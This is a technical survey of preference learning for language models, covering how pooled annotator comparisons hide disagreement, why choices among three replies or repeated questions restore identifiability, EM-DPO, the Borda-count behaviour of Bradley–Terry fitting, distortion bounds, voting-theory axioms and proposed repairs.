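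As a remedy, they asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better of two replies, and collected over 25,000 answers. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In one test, annotators also chose between two language models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favored a model the annotator considered at least as good as the other in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In a full training run, the two methods produced models that ranked the right reply higher about equally often, 52% of the time with stated amounts and 51% with ordinary DPO. When the researchers weighted each pair by the stated amount, the figures were 57% and 53%. On pairs that differed only in style, ordinary DPO did better, with 67% against 56%. Nobody paid, so the amounts may not match what the improvements were worth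 to the annotators.

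## Can pooled answers show that people differ?

Training data for language models usually come from many people, and the usual training methods ignore who gave which answer. If 70% of the answers favor reply A over reply B, everyone may lean slightly toward A, or 70% of people may always want A and the rest always want B. In the second case, no single reply can satisfy everyone, however much data the developer collects. Whether the developer can tell the two cases apart depends on how many replies each person compares and whether the developer can link answers from the same person.

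### One pair from each person

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, start from the linear reward model but give each person their own weights $b$. If $f(b)$ describes how common each set of weights is, the share of people who prefer one reply to another is

$$\int \sigma(b^\top\Delta)\,f(b)\,db,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two replies' features. Economists call this a random coefficients logit model.

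With one pairwise answer per person, $f$ isn't identifiable, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half the population has weights $b$ and the other half has exactly opposite weights, $-b$. For any two replies, the share of people who prefer the first is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(b^\top\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-b^\top\Delta)=\tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. If a concise reply is worth 2 units more than a long one to half the people and 2 units less to the rest, the first group picks it 88% of the time and the second group 12%. The pooled result is 50%, the same as if nobody cared about length.

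Uneven splits cause the same problem. A population with 60% at $b$ and 40% at $-b$ gives the same pooled answers as one with 20% at $b$ and 80% who are indifferent, because the 40% at $-b$ cancel out an equal number at $b$. A developer who sees a weak majority for concise replies therefore can't tell whether most people are indifferent or a large minority strongly objects.

Expanding the logistic function shows what is missing. If $v$ is one person's utility gap between the two replies, then for small gaps

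$$\sigma(v)=\frac12+\frac{v}{4}-\frac{v^3}{48}+\dots$$

Only odd powers of $v$ appear, so averaging over the population produces terms in the average of $v$ and the average of $v^3$, but none in the average of $v^2$, which measures how spread out people's preferences are.

### One choice from three

Asking each person to pick the best of three replies brings the even powers back. Suppose a concise reply has utility $v$ for some person and two long replies both have utility 0. The chance that this person picks the concise one is

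$$\frac{e^v}{e^v+2}=\frac13+\frac{2v}{9}+\frac{v^2}{27}+\dots,$$

so the pooled share now depends on the spread. In the example with gaps of 2 and −2, people who like concise replies pick the concise one 79% of the time and people who dislike them pick it 6% of the time. The pooled share is 43%, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent. A reply that divides people wins more often against two rivals than its even record in pairs would suggest.

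Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that such choices determine the whole distribution of weights. Researchers had by then used the model for thirty years. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF, where it requires four conditions:

- Each person chooses from at least three replies. Naming the best one is enough, so nobody has to rank the others.
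- Extreme preferences are rare enough that the averages of all the powers of the weights determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition. The lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail, doesn't.
- The features of each reply vary freely in every direction, at least over a small range around zero. The condition fails if long replies always cite sources and short ones never do.
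- The replies a person sees don't depend on that person's preferences. Assigning prompts at random ensures this. It probably fails when users judge replies to their own prompts, since people who ask for poems may value different things from people who ask for code.

The theorem also assumes that everyone's answers contain Gumbel noise. Without that assumption, identical people could produce the same 43% if they judged the concise reply more erratically than the long ones. *A Note on Nonparametric Identification of Distributions of Random Coefficients* (Fox, 2021) removes the assumption and recovers preferences and noise together. But its proof requires features that vary over a very large range, and sensible replies to one prompt may not differ that much. The earlier theorem needs only small variations.

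A similar result about pairs holds for normally distributed noise. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) lets the utilities of different items rise and fall together, and proves that pairwise choices can't reveal these correlations. Suppose A, B and C each win half their comparisons with one another. If the three utilities are independent and equally variable, each item is the best of the three a third of the time. If each person likes B and C almost equally, A is the best nearly half the time, because B and C split the rest. The paper therefore also recommends asking people for the best of three.

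Some reward models try to learn the spread from pairs anyway, by giving each reply an average reward and a standard deviation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that the averages and standard deviations share the arbitrary scale described earlier, so pairs can't determine the size of the spread. Its method therefore fixes the scale by adding information about individual replies, called anchors.

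### Several pairs from each person

A developer can also keep using pairs but ask each person about many different ones. Chidambaram and colleagues show when this determines an individual's weights. As before, a choice probability $p$ corresponds to a utility gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Setting this gap equal to $b^\top\Delta$ gives one linear equation in the unknown weights for each pair, so finding $d$ weights requires $d$ pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent. With 4,096 features, as in LLaMA 7B, a person would need to judge 4,096 such pairs, which takes 68 hours at one minute each. Even that isn't enough in practice, because one answer per pair doesn't reveal $p$. The number of pairs needed grows as reward models get larger, unless the developer describes each user with only a few numbers.

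Learning how much a population varies requires far fewer answers from each person than learning one person's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues' proof that pairwise comparisons are insufficient covers only one answer per person, although they describe the result as holding for any finite number. In their example, two answers per person are enough to detect the split. If everyone chooses between a concise and a long reply on two different prompts, with the same gaps of 2 and −2, 79% of people will choose the same style both times, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent.

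More generally, the chance that one person gives two particular answers is a product of two logistic functions. This product contains a term with $v_1v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the person's utility gaps in the two pairs. Higher even powers reappear in the same way, so two varied pairs per person can determine $f$ under the same conditions on weights and features as a choice from three options. The developer has to know which answers came from the same person, but annotators usually judge many pairs, so keeping their ID numbers may be enough.

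### Sorting people into types

Chidambaram and colleagues use such data to train a separate language model for each type of person. They assume a fixed number of types but don't know who belongs to which. Their method, EM-DPO, combines DPO with expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing each person's type and fitting the models.

Training starts with one copy of the language model per type. In the expectation step, the algorithm calculates the probability that person $i$ belongs to type $k$:

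$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{q_k\prod_j P_k(\text{answer } j)}{\sum_l q_l\prod_j P_l(\text{answer } j)}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the current estimate of type $k$'s share of the population, and $P_k$ is the probability that copy $k$ gives to each of the person's answers. As in ordinary DPO, the language model's probabilities serve as utilities. In the maximization step, the algorithm sets each $q_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all people. It then trains every copy on everyone's answers, weighting person $i$'s answers by $\gamma_{ik}$ when training copy $k$. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the types stabilize.

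Suppose two types of people are equally common, and a person gives answers that each have probability 0.8 under the first type and 0.3 under the second. After one such answer, the probability that the person belongs to the first type is 73%. After three, it is 95%. One answer per person is therefore too little to assign most people to a type with confidence, even when the data as a whole identify the types.

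The result also depends on the starting point. If all the copies started out identical, everyone would belong equally to every type and the copies would never separate. The researchers therefore began with groups from a simpler clustering method. They also had to choose the number of types, and they based that choice on detailed preference data from a small, varied set of users.

#### Countries and personalities

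The first test of EM-DPO used simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, whose answers followed national opinion polls. Each of 1,500 training users answered 32 pairwise questions. Compared with a single DPO model, EM-DPO raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain and from 75.4% to 76.7% for Pakistan, but lowered it slightly for Indonesia and Mexico. There was little to gain, since even models trained with the correct country labels were at most 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the single model.

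The second test reproduced the $b$ and $-b$ example. The researchers simulated people with three personalities who chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Each personality weighted five traits, and the utility of a phrase depended on its scores for those traits. Personality P1 had weights of 3 for openness, 2 for extraversion and −2.5 for neuroticism. P2 had the opposite weights, and P3 valued conscientiousness and agreeableness instead. P1 and P2 each made up 30% of the population, and P3 the other 40%. Each simulated person answered one question about either two or three phrases. The researchers trained Mistral 7B for five rounds and measured how often the best-suited copy preferred the right phrase.

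| Training method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO with pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO with triples | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Triples raised accuracy by 6.9 points for P1 and 3.4 points for P2, the two groups whose preferences cancel out in pairs. For P3, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, and the single model did better than either version of EM-DPO. This makes sense because P1 and P2 together look indifferent in pooled pairs. The only visible preferences are P3's, so a model trained on everyone learns them too.

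The experiment is weaker evidence for triples than the proof is. A choice from three near-tied items carries about a third more information than a choice from two, so some of the improvement could come from more data. A fairer test would have given the pairwise version a third more people. The researchers report no margins of error. If they measured each accuracy on 256 test questions, the number listed in their settings, its standard error would be about 3 points, and the gain for P2 could easily be due to chance.

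With triples, P1 and P2 also stayed far below the 76–77% that models reached with known personalities and plenty of data. Fox and colleagues' theorem shows that infinitely many choices determine the distribution, but not that a real dataset is large enough to find it. For EM-DPO, the researchers settled on four types for both datasets, although the personality data contained only three. Real preferences probably don't fall into a few distinct types, as Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge.

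### Noise, lasting disagreement or no preference

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone has a preference, even if their answers are noisy. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds people who have no preference but must choose anyway. The paper doesn't assume utilities, and it considers one question at a time. An even split between A and B could then have three different causes.

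| Cause of a 50–50 split | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | People abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans neither way and answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer can average more answers to reduce noise, but lasting disagreement is a reason to personalize the system, and a lack of preference is a reason to ask a better question. All three causes produce identical anonymous answers, so any test that uses only those answers to tell two of the causes apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of the two.

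Saravanan and colleagues also work out what remains possible when the split is uneven. Let $m$ be a person's lean, meaning the chance that they choose A minus the chance that they choose B. Its average over the population is $\mu$, and its variance, $\tau$, measures lasting disagreement. Let $\alpha$ be the average chance that someone has no preference, and suppose such people choose by tossing a fair coin. The share of answers for A is $(1+\mu)/2$, which determines $\mu$. The other two quantities can't be negative, but otherwise they can take any values that satisfy

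$$\alpha+|\mu|\le 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tau+\alpha+\mu^2\le 1.$$

If 70% of answers favor A, then $\mu$ is 0.4. Everyone may lean toward A by the same amount, which makes $\tau$ zero, or 70% of people may always choose A and 30% always B, which makes $\tau$ 0.84. Or 60% of people may have no preference while the other 40% always choose A.

#### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question to the same person separates noise from lasting disagreement. Write $+1$ for an answer of A and $-1$ for an answer of B. Two answers $Y$ and $Y'$ differ exactly when their product is $-1$, so

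$$P(Y\neq Y')=\frac{1-E[YY']}{2}.$$

If the answers come from two people chosen at random, they are independent and each has average $\mu$, so $E[YY']=\mu^2$. If both come from one person with lean $m$, each has average $m$, and the product has average $m^2$. Averaged over everyone, this is $\mu^2+\tau$. The two disagreement rates are therefore

$$D_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2},\qquad D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2},$$

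and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tau=2\,(D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}).$$

If two people disagree 42% of the time and a person disagrees with their own earlier answer 32% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.2. The 32% matches the study in which people repeated their judgments after three days. Random pairs of people can't disagree more than half the time, so with that much inconsistency $\tau$ can't average more than 0.36, however diverse the annotators are.

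The identity assumes that the two answers are independent once the person is fixed. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it, which lowers $D_{\text{same}}$ and makes noise look like lasting disagreement. A developer should therefore leave some time between the two questions. Lasting disagreement may also arise because annotators read the instructions differently, not because their values differ, and Saravanan and colleagues stress that their method can't distinguish these cases.

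Two answers per person reveal how much people's choice probabilities vary, but not the shape of the distribution. Suppose 20% of people choose A 98% of the time and the other 80% choose it 38% of the time. In a second population, 20% choose A 2% of the time and 80% choose it 62% of the time. In both, A gets half the answers, and people asked twice give the same answer 62% of the time. Yet under Bradley–Terry the average utility gap favors A by 0.39 in the first population and B by 0.39 in the second, so ranking replies by average utility would give opposite results. A third answer per person would separate these two populations, but *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that no fixed number of repeats of one comparison is always enough to determine the ranking. For any such number, there are two populations that give the same pattern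 of answers even though the average that decides the ranking is positive in one and negative in the other.

#### Letting people abstain

Repeated questions can't separate random answers from a lack of preference, because both make people inconsistent. A "no preference" button separates them directly, since the share of people who press it is $\alpha$. The button doesn't measure $\tau$, so a developer needs both the button and repeated questions to distinguish all three causes.

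Without the button, the problem can be worse than the coin-toss assumption suggests. If nobody has a preference but 70% of people pick the longer reply just to finish the task, the data look like a clear preference for long replies, and even $\mu$ is no longer identifiable. Showing the replies in random order cancels out a habit of picking the one on the left, but not a habit of picking the longer one.

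Some people will press the button because they find two replies equally good, and others because they can't compare a funny reply with an accurate one. A single button records only the total number of presses, so a developer who wants to tell these reasons apart needs two buttons.

#### How much extra data?

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic answers, generated from the same mathematical model as their proofs. They created 360 questions, a third for each cause, and tried to identify the right response to each. With 512 anonymous answers per question, they did little better than guessing. Repeated answers from the same person let them pick out the questions with lasting disagreement, and abstentions let them pick out those where many people had no preference. They needed both to identify all three causes reliably. The simulated people followed the assumptions exactly,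 so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with annotators who remember their answers or misuse the option to abstain.

The simulation used at most 64 repeats and 64 abstention answers per question, far fewer than the theoretical guarantee requires. Being 95% confident that all 360 responses are right requires about 20,000 repeated pairs of answers, 81,000 anonymous answers and 1,300 abstention answers for every question. These bounds are conservative, but most preference datasets have just one answer per question.

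Estimating the average lasting disagreement across a whole dataset takes far fewer judgments than estimating it for each question, because the identity for $\tau$ also holds for averages over questions. A developer could ask people to repeat 2,000 judgments, each on a different pair of replies, and have a second person judge another 2,000 pairs. The standard error of the average $\tau$ would then be at most about 0.03. This would show whether people differ substantially, but not which questions they disagree on.

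## Whose ranking does one model fitted to many people learn?

Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B by 3 units. A's average utility is 0.2 lower than B's, because $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$. Under Bradley–Terry, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group picks it 5% of the time, so A wins 52.6% of all comparisons. A developer who pools the answers and fits one utility to each reply will conclude that A is better by $\ln(0.526/0.474)$, or about 0.10.

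Collecting more answers of this kind doesn't help. The logistic function flattens as the utility gap grows, so making a strong preference even stronger hardly changes the pooled result. If the minority preferred B by 100 units instead of 3, A would still win 51.2% of comparisons.

### Why pooled fitting follows the Borda count

With two replies, the fitted order is simply the majority's. For any number of replies, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it follows the Borda count, which is each item's average win rate. Let $p_{ij}$ be the pooled share of answers that favor item $i$ over item $j$, and suppose the analyst draws pairs uniformly. At the maximum of the likelihood, a small change in any fitted utility $\hat u_i$ no longer improves the fit, which requires

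$$\sum_j \sigma(\hat u_i-\hat u_j)=\sum_j p_{ij}.$$

The right side is the item's Borda count multiplied by the number of items. The fitted model therefore reproduces each item's overall win rate, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side is larger for items with higher fitted utilities, so the fitted utilities and Borda counts put the items in the same order. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that the rewards implied by DPO also put items in Borda count order.

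If people never made errors, an item's Borda count would be its average percentile in their individual rankings. Moving an item up ten percentiles counts the same whether the person cares about the difference a little or a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, although a minority of students badly need the information.

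The Borda count ranks replies in the same order as average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across replies and have the same well-behaved distribution for each one. The two orders can differ when some replies divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they can differ even when a majority prefers the reply with higher average utility in every pair. They also point out that annotators can gain influence by misreporting their preferences. Someone whose favorite reply has one close rival can lower the rival's Borda count by claiming to like it least.

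### Irrelevant replies and strong minorities

A reply's Borda count depends on which other replies people compare it with. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of people, whose utilities for three replies are as follows.

| Reply | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Q | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If people compare only P and Q, Q wins 50.2% of the time, which matches the ranking by average utility. Reply R is nobody's favorite, but adding it puts P ahead. P beats R 86% of the time, while Q beats R only 63% because type 1 slightly prefers R to Q. The Borda counts become 0.62 for P and 0.55 for Q.

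The learned ranking also depends on how often each reply is compared. If R has a utility of 4 for both types, raising its share of the sampled replies from 2% to 4% moves P ahead of Q. This happens even with infinitely many answers.

In another of their examples, 90% of people slightly prefer the first of two replies, giving it a utility of 1 and the second 0.5. The other 10% also give the second reply 0.5, but they find the first offensive and give it −10. The first reply wins 56% of comparisons, even though its average utility is −0.1 and the second's is 0.5. Fitting one model to everyone's comparisons can also favor a compromise that few people want. If a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium ones, medium summaries can have the highest Borda count and the lowest average utility.

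To see how often sampling matters outside constructed examples, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, they could change the Borda order by comparing some answers more often than others, and for 136 this changed the top answer. But the respondents had only given their own answers and hadn't compared the possible answers with each other, so the estimated utilities depend heavily on the researchers' model.

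### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss with a ratio called distortion in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and prefers reply $i$ to reply $j$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda(u_i-u_j))$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more predictable answers. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves with unlimited data, in the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 therefore achieves at least half of the highest achievable average utility in every population.

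When each person answers one pairwise question and there are many replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

If people choose their favorite possible reply over their least favorite 99% of the time, $\lambda$ is 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. To see why, suppose 1% of people give one special reply a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the other 99% give the special reply 0 and each of the others 0.0043. Every reply, including the special one, then wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The special reply's average utility is 2.34 times as high as that of the others, but the analyst can't tell which reply it is and has to guess.

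Gölz and colleagues favor Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two language models, won by the one whose reply people prefer. It produces a model that no other permitted model beats more than half the time, without fitting a utility to each reply. The method's guarantee is the best possible, while RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse.

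| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift from the starting model | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $\lambda/2$ | About $\lambda/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\lambda$, at most of order $\lambda^2$ (for large $\lambda$) | Can grow exponentially with $\lambda$ |

A limit on drift from the starting model makes RLHF worse because the fitted rewards may depend on comparisons with replies that the final model can't produce. Suppose 96% of people give reply Z a utility of 1, X 0.22 and Y 0, while the other 4% give Y a utility of 1 and the others 0. Y beats Z 4.9% of the time, and X beats Z 4.6% of the time. If nearly all comparisons involve Z, the reward model scores Y above X. This does no harm if the language model can learn to write Z. But if the starting model almost never writes Z and the limit keeps it that way, training favors Y over X,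 even though Y's average utility is 0.04 and X's is 0.21. In a similar example with $\lambda = 10$, the average utility of the chosen reply is about 640 times too low.

This example relies on a large mismatch between the replies people compared and the ones the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared replies come from the starting model. They show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the data collection also determines which replies are paired. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both cases, but it doesn't recover average utility. In the opening example it would choose A, because A wins 52.6% of the time.

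### How many times must each person answer?

The same problem affects leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and pick the better one. The site ranks the language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to all users' votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked language model may therefore be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

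Repeated answers from the same person can provide the missing information. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao calculate how many are needed to rank models by average utility. Each person compares the same two models $d$ times on the same task, with independent noise each time. $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

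Estimating each person's utility gap from their own answers and then averaging the estimates gives a biased result if the analyst keeps every estimate within the known range of possible gaps. When someone's true gap is at the top of the range, an unlucky set of answers lowers the estimate, but a lucky set can't raise it above the limit. The estimate is therefore too low on average, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$. Adding more people doesn't cancel this error, and the method can require on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats per person.

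Aiyer and Shao correct this by changing how the analyst turns wins into a gap. If a model wins $W$ of the $d$ comparisons, they replace the usual estimate, $\ln\frac{W}{d-W}$, with

$$H_W-H_{d-W},\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,\quad H_0=0.$$

The expected value of this estimate is the sum of the first $d$ terms of the series

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k},$$

where $p$ is the person's true choice probability. The missing terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows, so the number of repeats needed is only of order $\log(1/\Delta)$. Halving $\Delta$ adds a fixed number of repeats instead of quadrupling them, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. In the opening example, the corrected average still favors A with seven answers per person and first favors B with eight.

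Most people don't have to make that many comparisons. The term $p^k$ is the chance of winning all of the first $k$ comparisons, so the analyst can stop at a random point for each person and give the later terms extra weight to compensate. In one set of simulations, this method used an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person and task, although a few cases required many more.

Real leaderboards have much less suitable data. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each, and a user's votes can cover different prompts and models. Aiyer and Shao's test with Arena data used simulated repeats, so it doesn't show whether real users would give independent answers to the same question.

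### Objections from voting theory

Pooled fitting can also fail standards other than average utility. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues judge reward models by two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the final ranking to place one reply above another if everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the final ranking to agree with the majority on every pair if the model can represent a ranking that does.

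The example with P, Q and R violates majority consistency because most answers favor Q over P, Q over R and P over R, but the pooled fit puts P first. Pareto optimality holds when every reply has its own free utility, because a reply that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count. Pareto optimality can fail when replies share weights, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports for linear reward models trained to the optimum.

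Suppose, for example, that each joke in a reply is worth 5 units to 70% of people and −5 to the rest, while everyone values a source at 0.05. People compare three pairs equally often: one joke against none, two jokes and a source against neither, and a source against no source. In the first two comparisons, the reply with jokes wins about 70% of the time, because one joke already makes each person's choice almost certain. But a single linear model predicts that two jokes will win more often than one. Fitting it to these nearly equal results gives the source a weight of −0.08, although everyone likes sources.

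Ge and colleagues base their remedy on Copeland's voting rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in a majority vote. Their version produces a linear ranking that satisfies both requirements. It ignores how strongly people feel, so it would also choose A in the opening example.

Another objection is that adding near copies of R to the data can reverse the order of P and Q without adding any new opinion, because it has the same effect as sampling R more often. This could happen by accident if a language model keeps writing similar replies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed in 2025 that reward models should be robust to such clones. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss meets this requirement. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns against expecting any rule to satisfy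 every reasonable requirement, since classical results in voting theory rule out a perfect way to combine preferences.

### Proposed repairs

#### Counting correct predictions

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps the usual anonymous data and changes only the loss. It first shows that, in a linear model whose feature differences are normally distributed, pooled fitting produces weights that point in the same direction as a weighted average of individual weights. Each person counts in proportion to their average value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that they choose one option over the other. This value is close to zero for someone whose choices are nearly certain, so the people with the strongest preferences have the least influence.

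The sign estimator finds the utilities that correctly predict the most answers, without rewarding confident predictions. It recovers the order by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, as in a normal distribution, because the majority then always prefers the reply with the higher average utility. The deviations in the opening example aren't symmetric, so the sign estimator still picks A. It also learns more slowly than an ordinary fit. Its error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$ with $n$ comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary fit.

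Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. It disagreed with the population's average utility on about 8% of pairs, compared with about 12% for the usual loss. It also did better than a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into types. The simulated population wasn't exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences, and real people may differ from one another in ways the method handles less well.

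#### Using only unanimous panels

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can recover average utility from a panel with one person of each type. The odds that everyone picks A, as opposed to everyone picking B, are the product of the individual odds, which is $e$ raised to the sum of their utility gaps. For a ten-person panel matching the opening example, the sum is $7 \times 1 - 3 \times 3 = -2$. Dividing by ten gives the correct average, −0.2. But only about one such panel in 10,000 would be unanimous.

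Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best model for average utility must discard every comparison on which the panel disagrees. In their test on Llama 3 8B, with three simulated types who preferred replies of different lengths, the unanimous loss raised agreement with average utility from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. The researchers resampled each panel's answers until everyone agreed, so these gains required many more labels. To use fewer labels, they suggest fitting a reward model to each type and averaging the scores, which requires knowing people's types.

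#### Keeping more than one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues give each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single number. They trained reward models on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the models that information. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score 25% of the time. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its distribution, which penalizes replies that annotators disagree about, reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

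In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the models that score one reply higher equals the share of people who prefer it. A set with on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ models can keep the average squared error below $\varepsilon$. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt, but their practical training method achieved a lower error than the best possible single reward model.

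A developer can train one language model on each reward model, then either show users several replies, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. The reward models don't correspond to real groups, because groups can't be identified from anonymous answers. The approach also assumes that each annotator has a definite preference, so it treats noise as disagreement. In the opening example, reward models that prefer B would get 47.4% of the weight, although only 30% of people prefer B.

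### Is average utility the right target?

Most of these criticisms assume that a developer should maximize average utility. Aouad and colleagues justify this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a sum of individual utilities from assumptions about rational choice. Shirali and colleagues add a reason specific to preference data. A rule such as "maximize the utility of the worst-off person" can give different results depending on the arbitrary constants in people's utilities. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem, and they see equal weights as the natural choice.

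Weighting people equally still requires a common unit of utility, but Bradley–Terry measures each person's utilities relative to that person's own noise. Suppose the 30% who prefer B in the opening example are half as noisy as everyone else. Their answers imply a gap of 3, but on the majority's scale the gap is 1.5. Average utility then favors A by 0.25, although nobody's answers have changed. If a developer measures strength of preference by consistency, annotators can also gain influence by giving the same answer every time.

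Even with a common unit, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient", since a high average can hide poor results for some groups. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether high average utility is the right goal. Shirali and colleagues consider the choice a matter of policy and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, points out that earlier steps, such as choosing whom to ask or weighting annotators by how many answers they give, also decide whose preferences count.

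## What does a fitted model return when no utility explains the choices?

Most of the examples so far assumed that each person has a utility for every reply, but even one person's choices may not fit any set of utilities. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. The utilities would have to satisfy $u_A > u_B > u_C > u_A$, which is impossible. No ranking fits these choices either, because every order of the three items contradicts at least one of the majorities.

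An analyst can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to these answers, and the procedure gives no warning. Each item wins half its comparisons, so all three fitted utilities are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The output is the same as it would be for someone indifferent between the items, although this person has a clear preference in every pair.

### Transitivity with noisy answers

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Noisy answers call for a version in terms of probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity concerns only majorities: if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that A must beat C at least as often as in the more lopsided of the other two results:

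$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong version because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. Any random utility model with independent noise that has the same distribution for every item also satisfies it.

Choices can break the strong version without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison recovers this order. But the model predicts 68%, 68% and 82% for those three comparisons, so its utility gaps give the wrong choice probabilities.

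### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming utilities. For every pair of replies to a prompt, the data encode the share of comparisons that each reply wins. Bradley–Terry can reproduce these shares exactly if and only if every reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a positive number $h(x,y)$ such that

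$$\frac{\text{share of wins for } y \text{ over } y'}{\text{share of wins for } y' \text{ over } y}=\frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}.$$

The logarithm of $h$ is then the utility. Multiplying these ratios around any loop of items must give 1, because each $h$ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. In the 70% cycle, each ratio is 7/3 and their product is 12.7, not 1.

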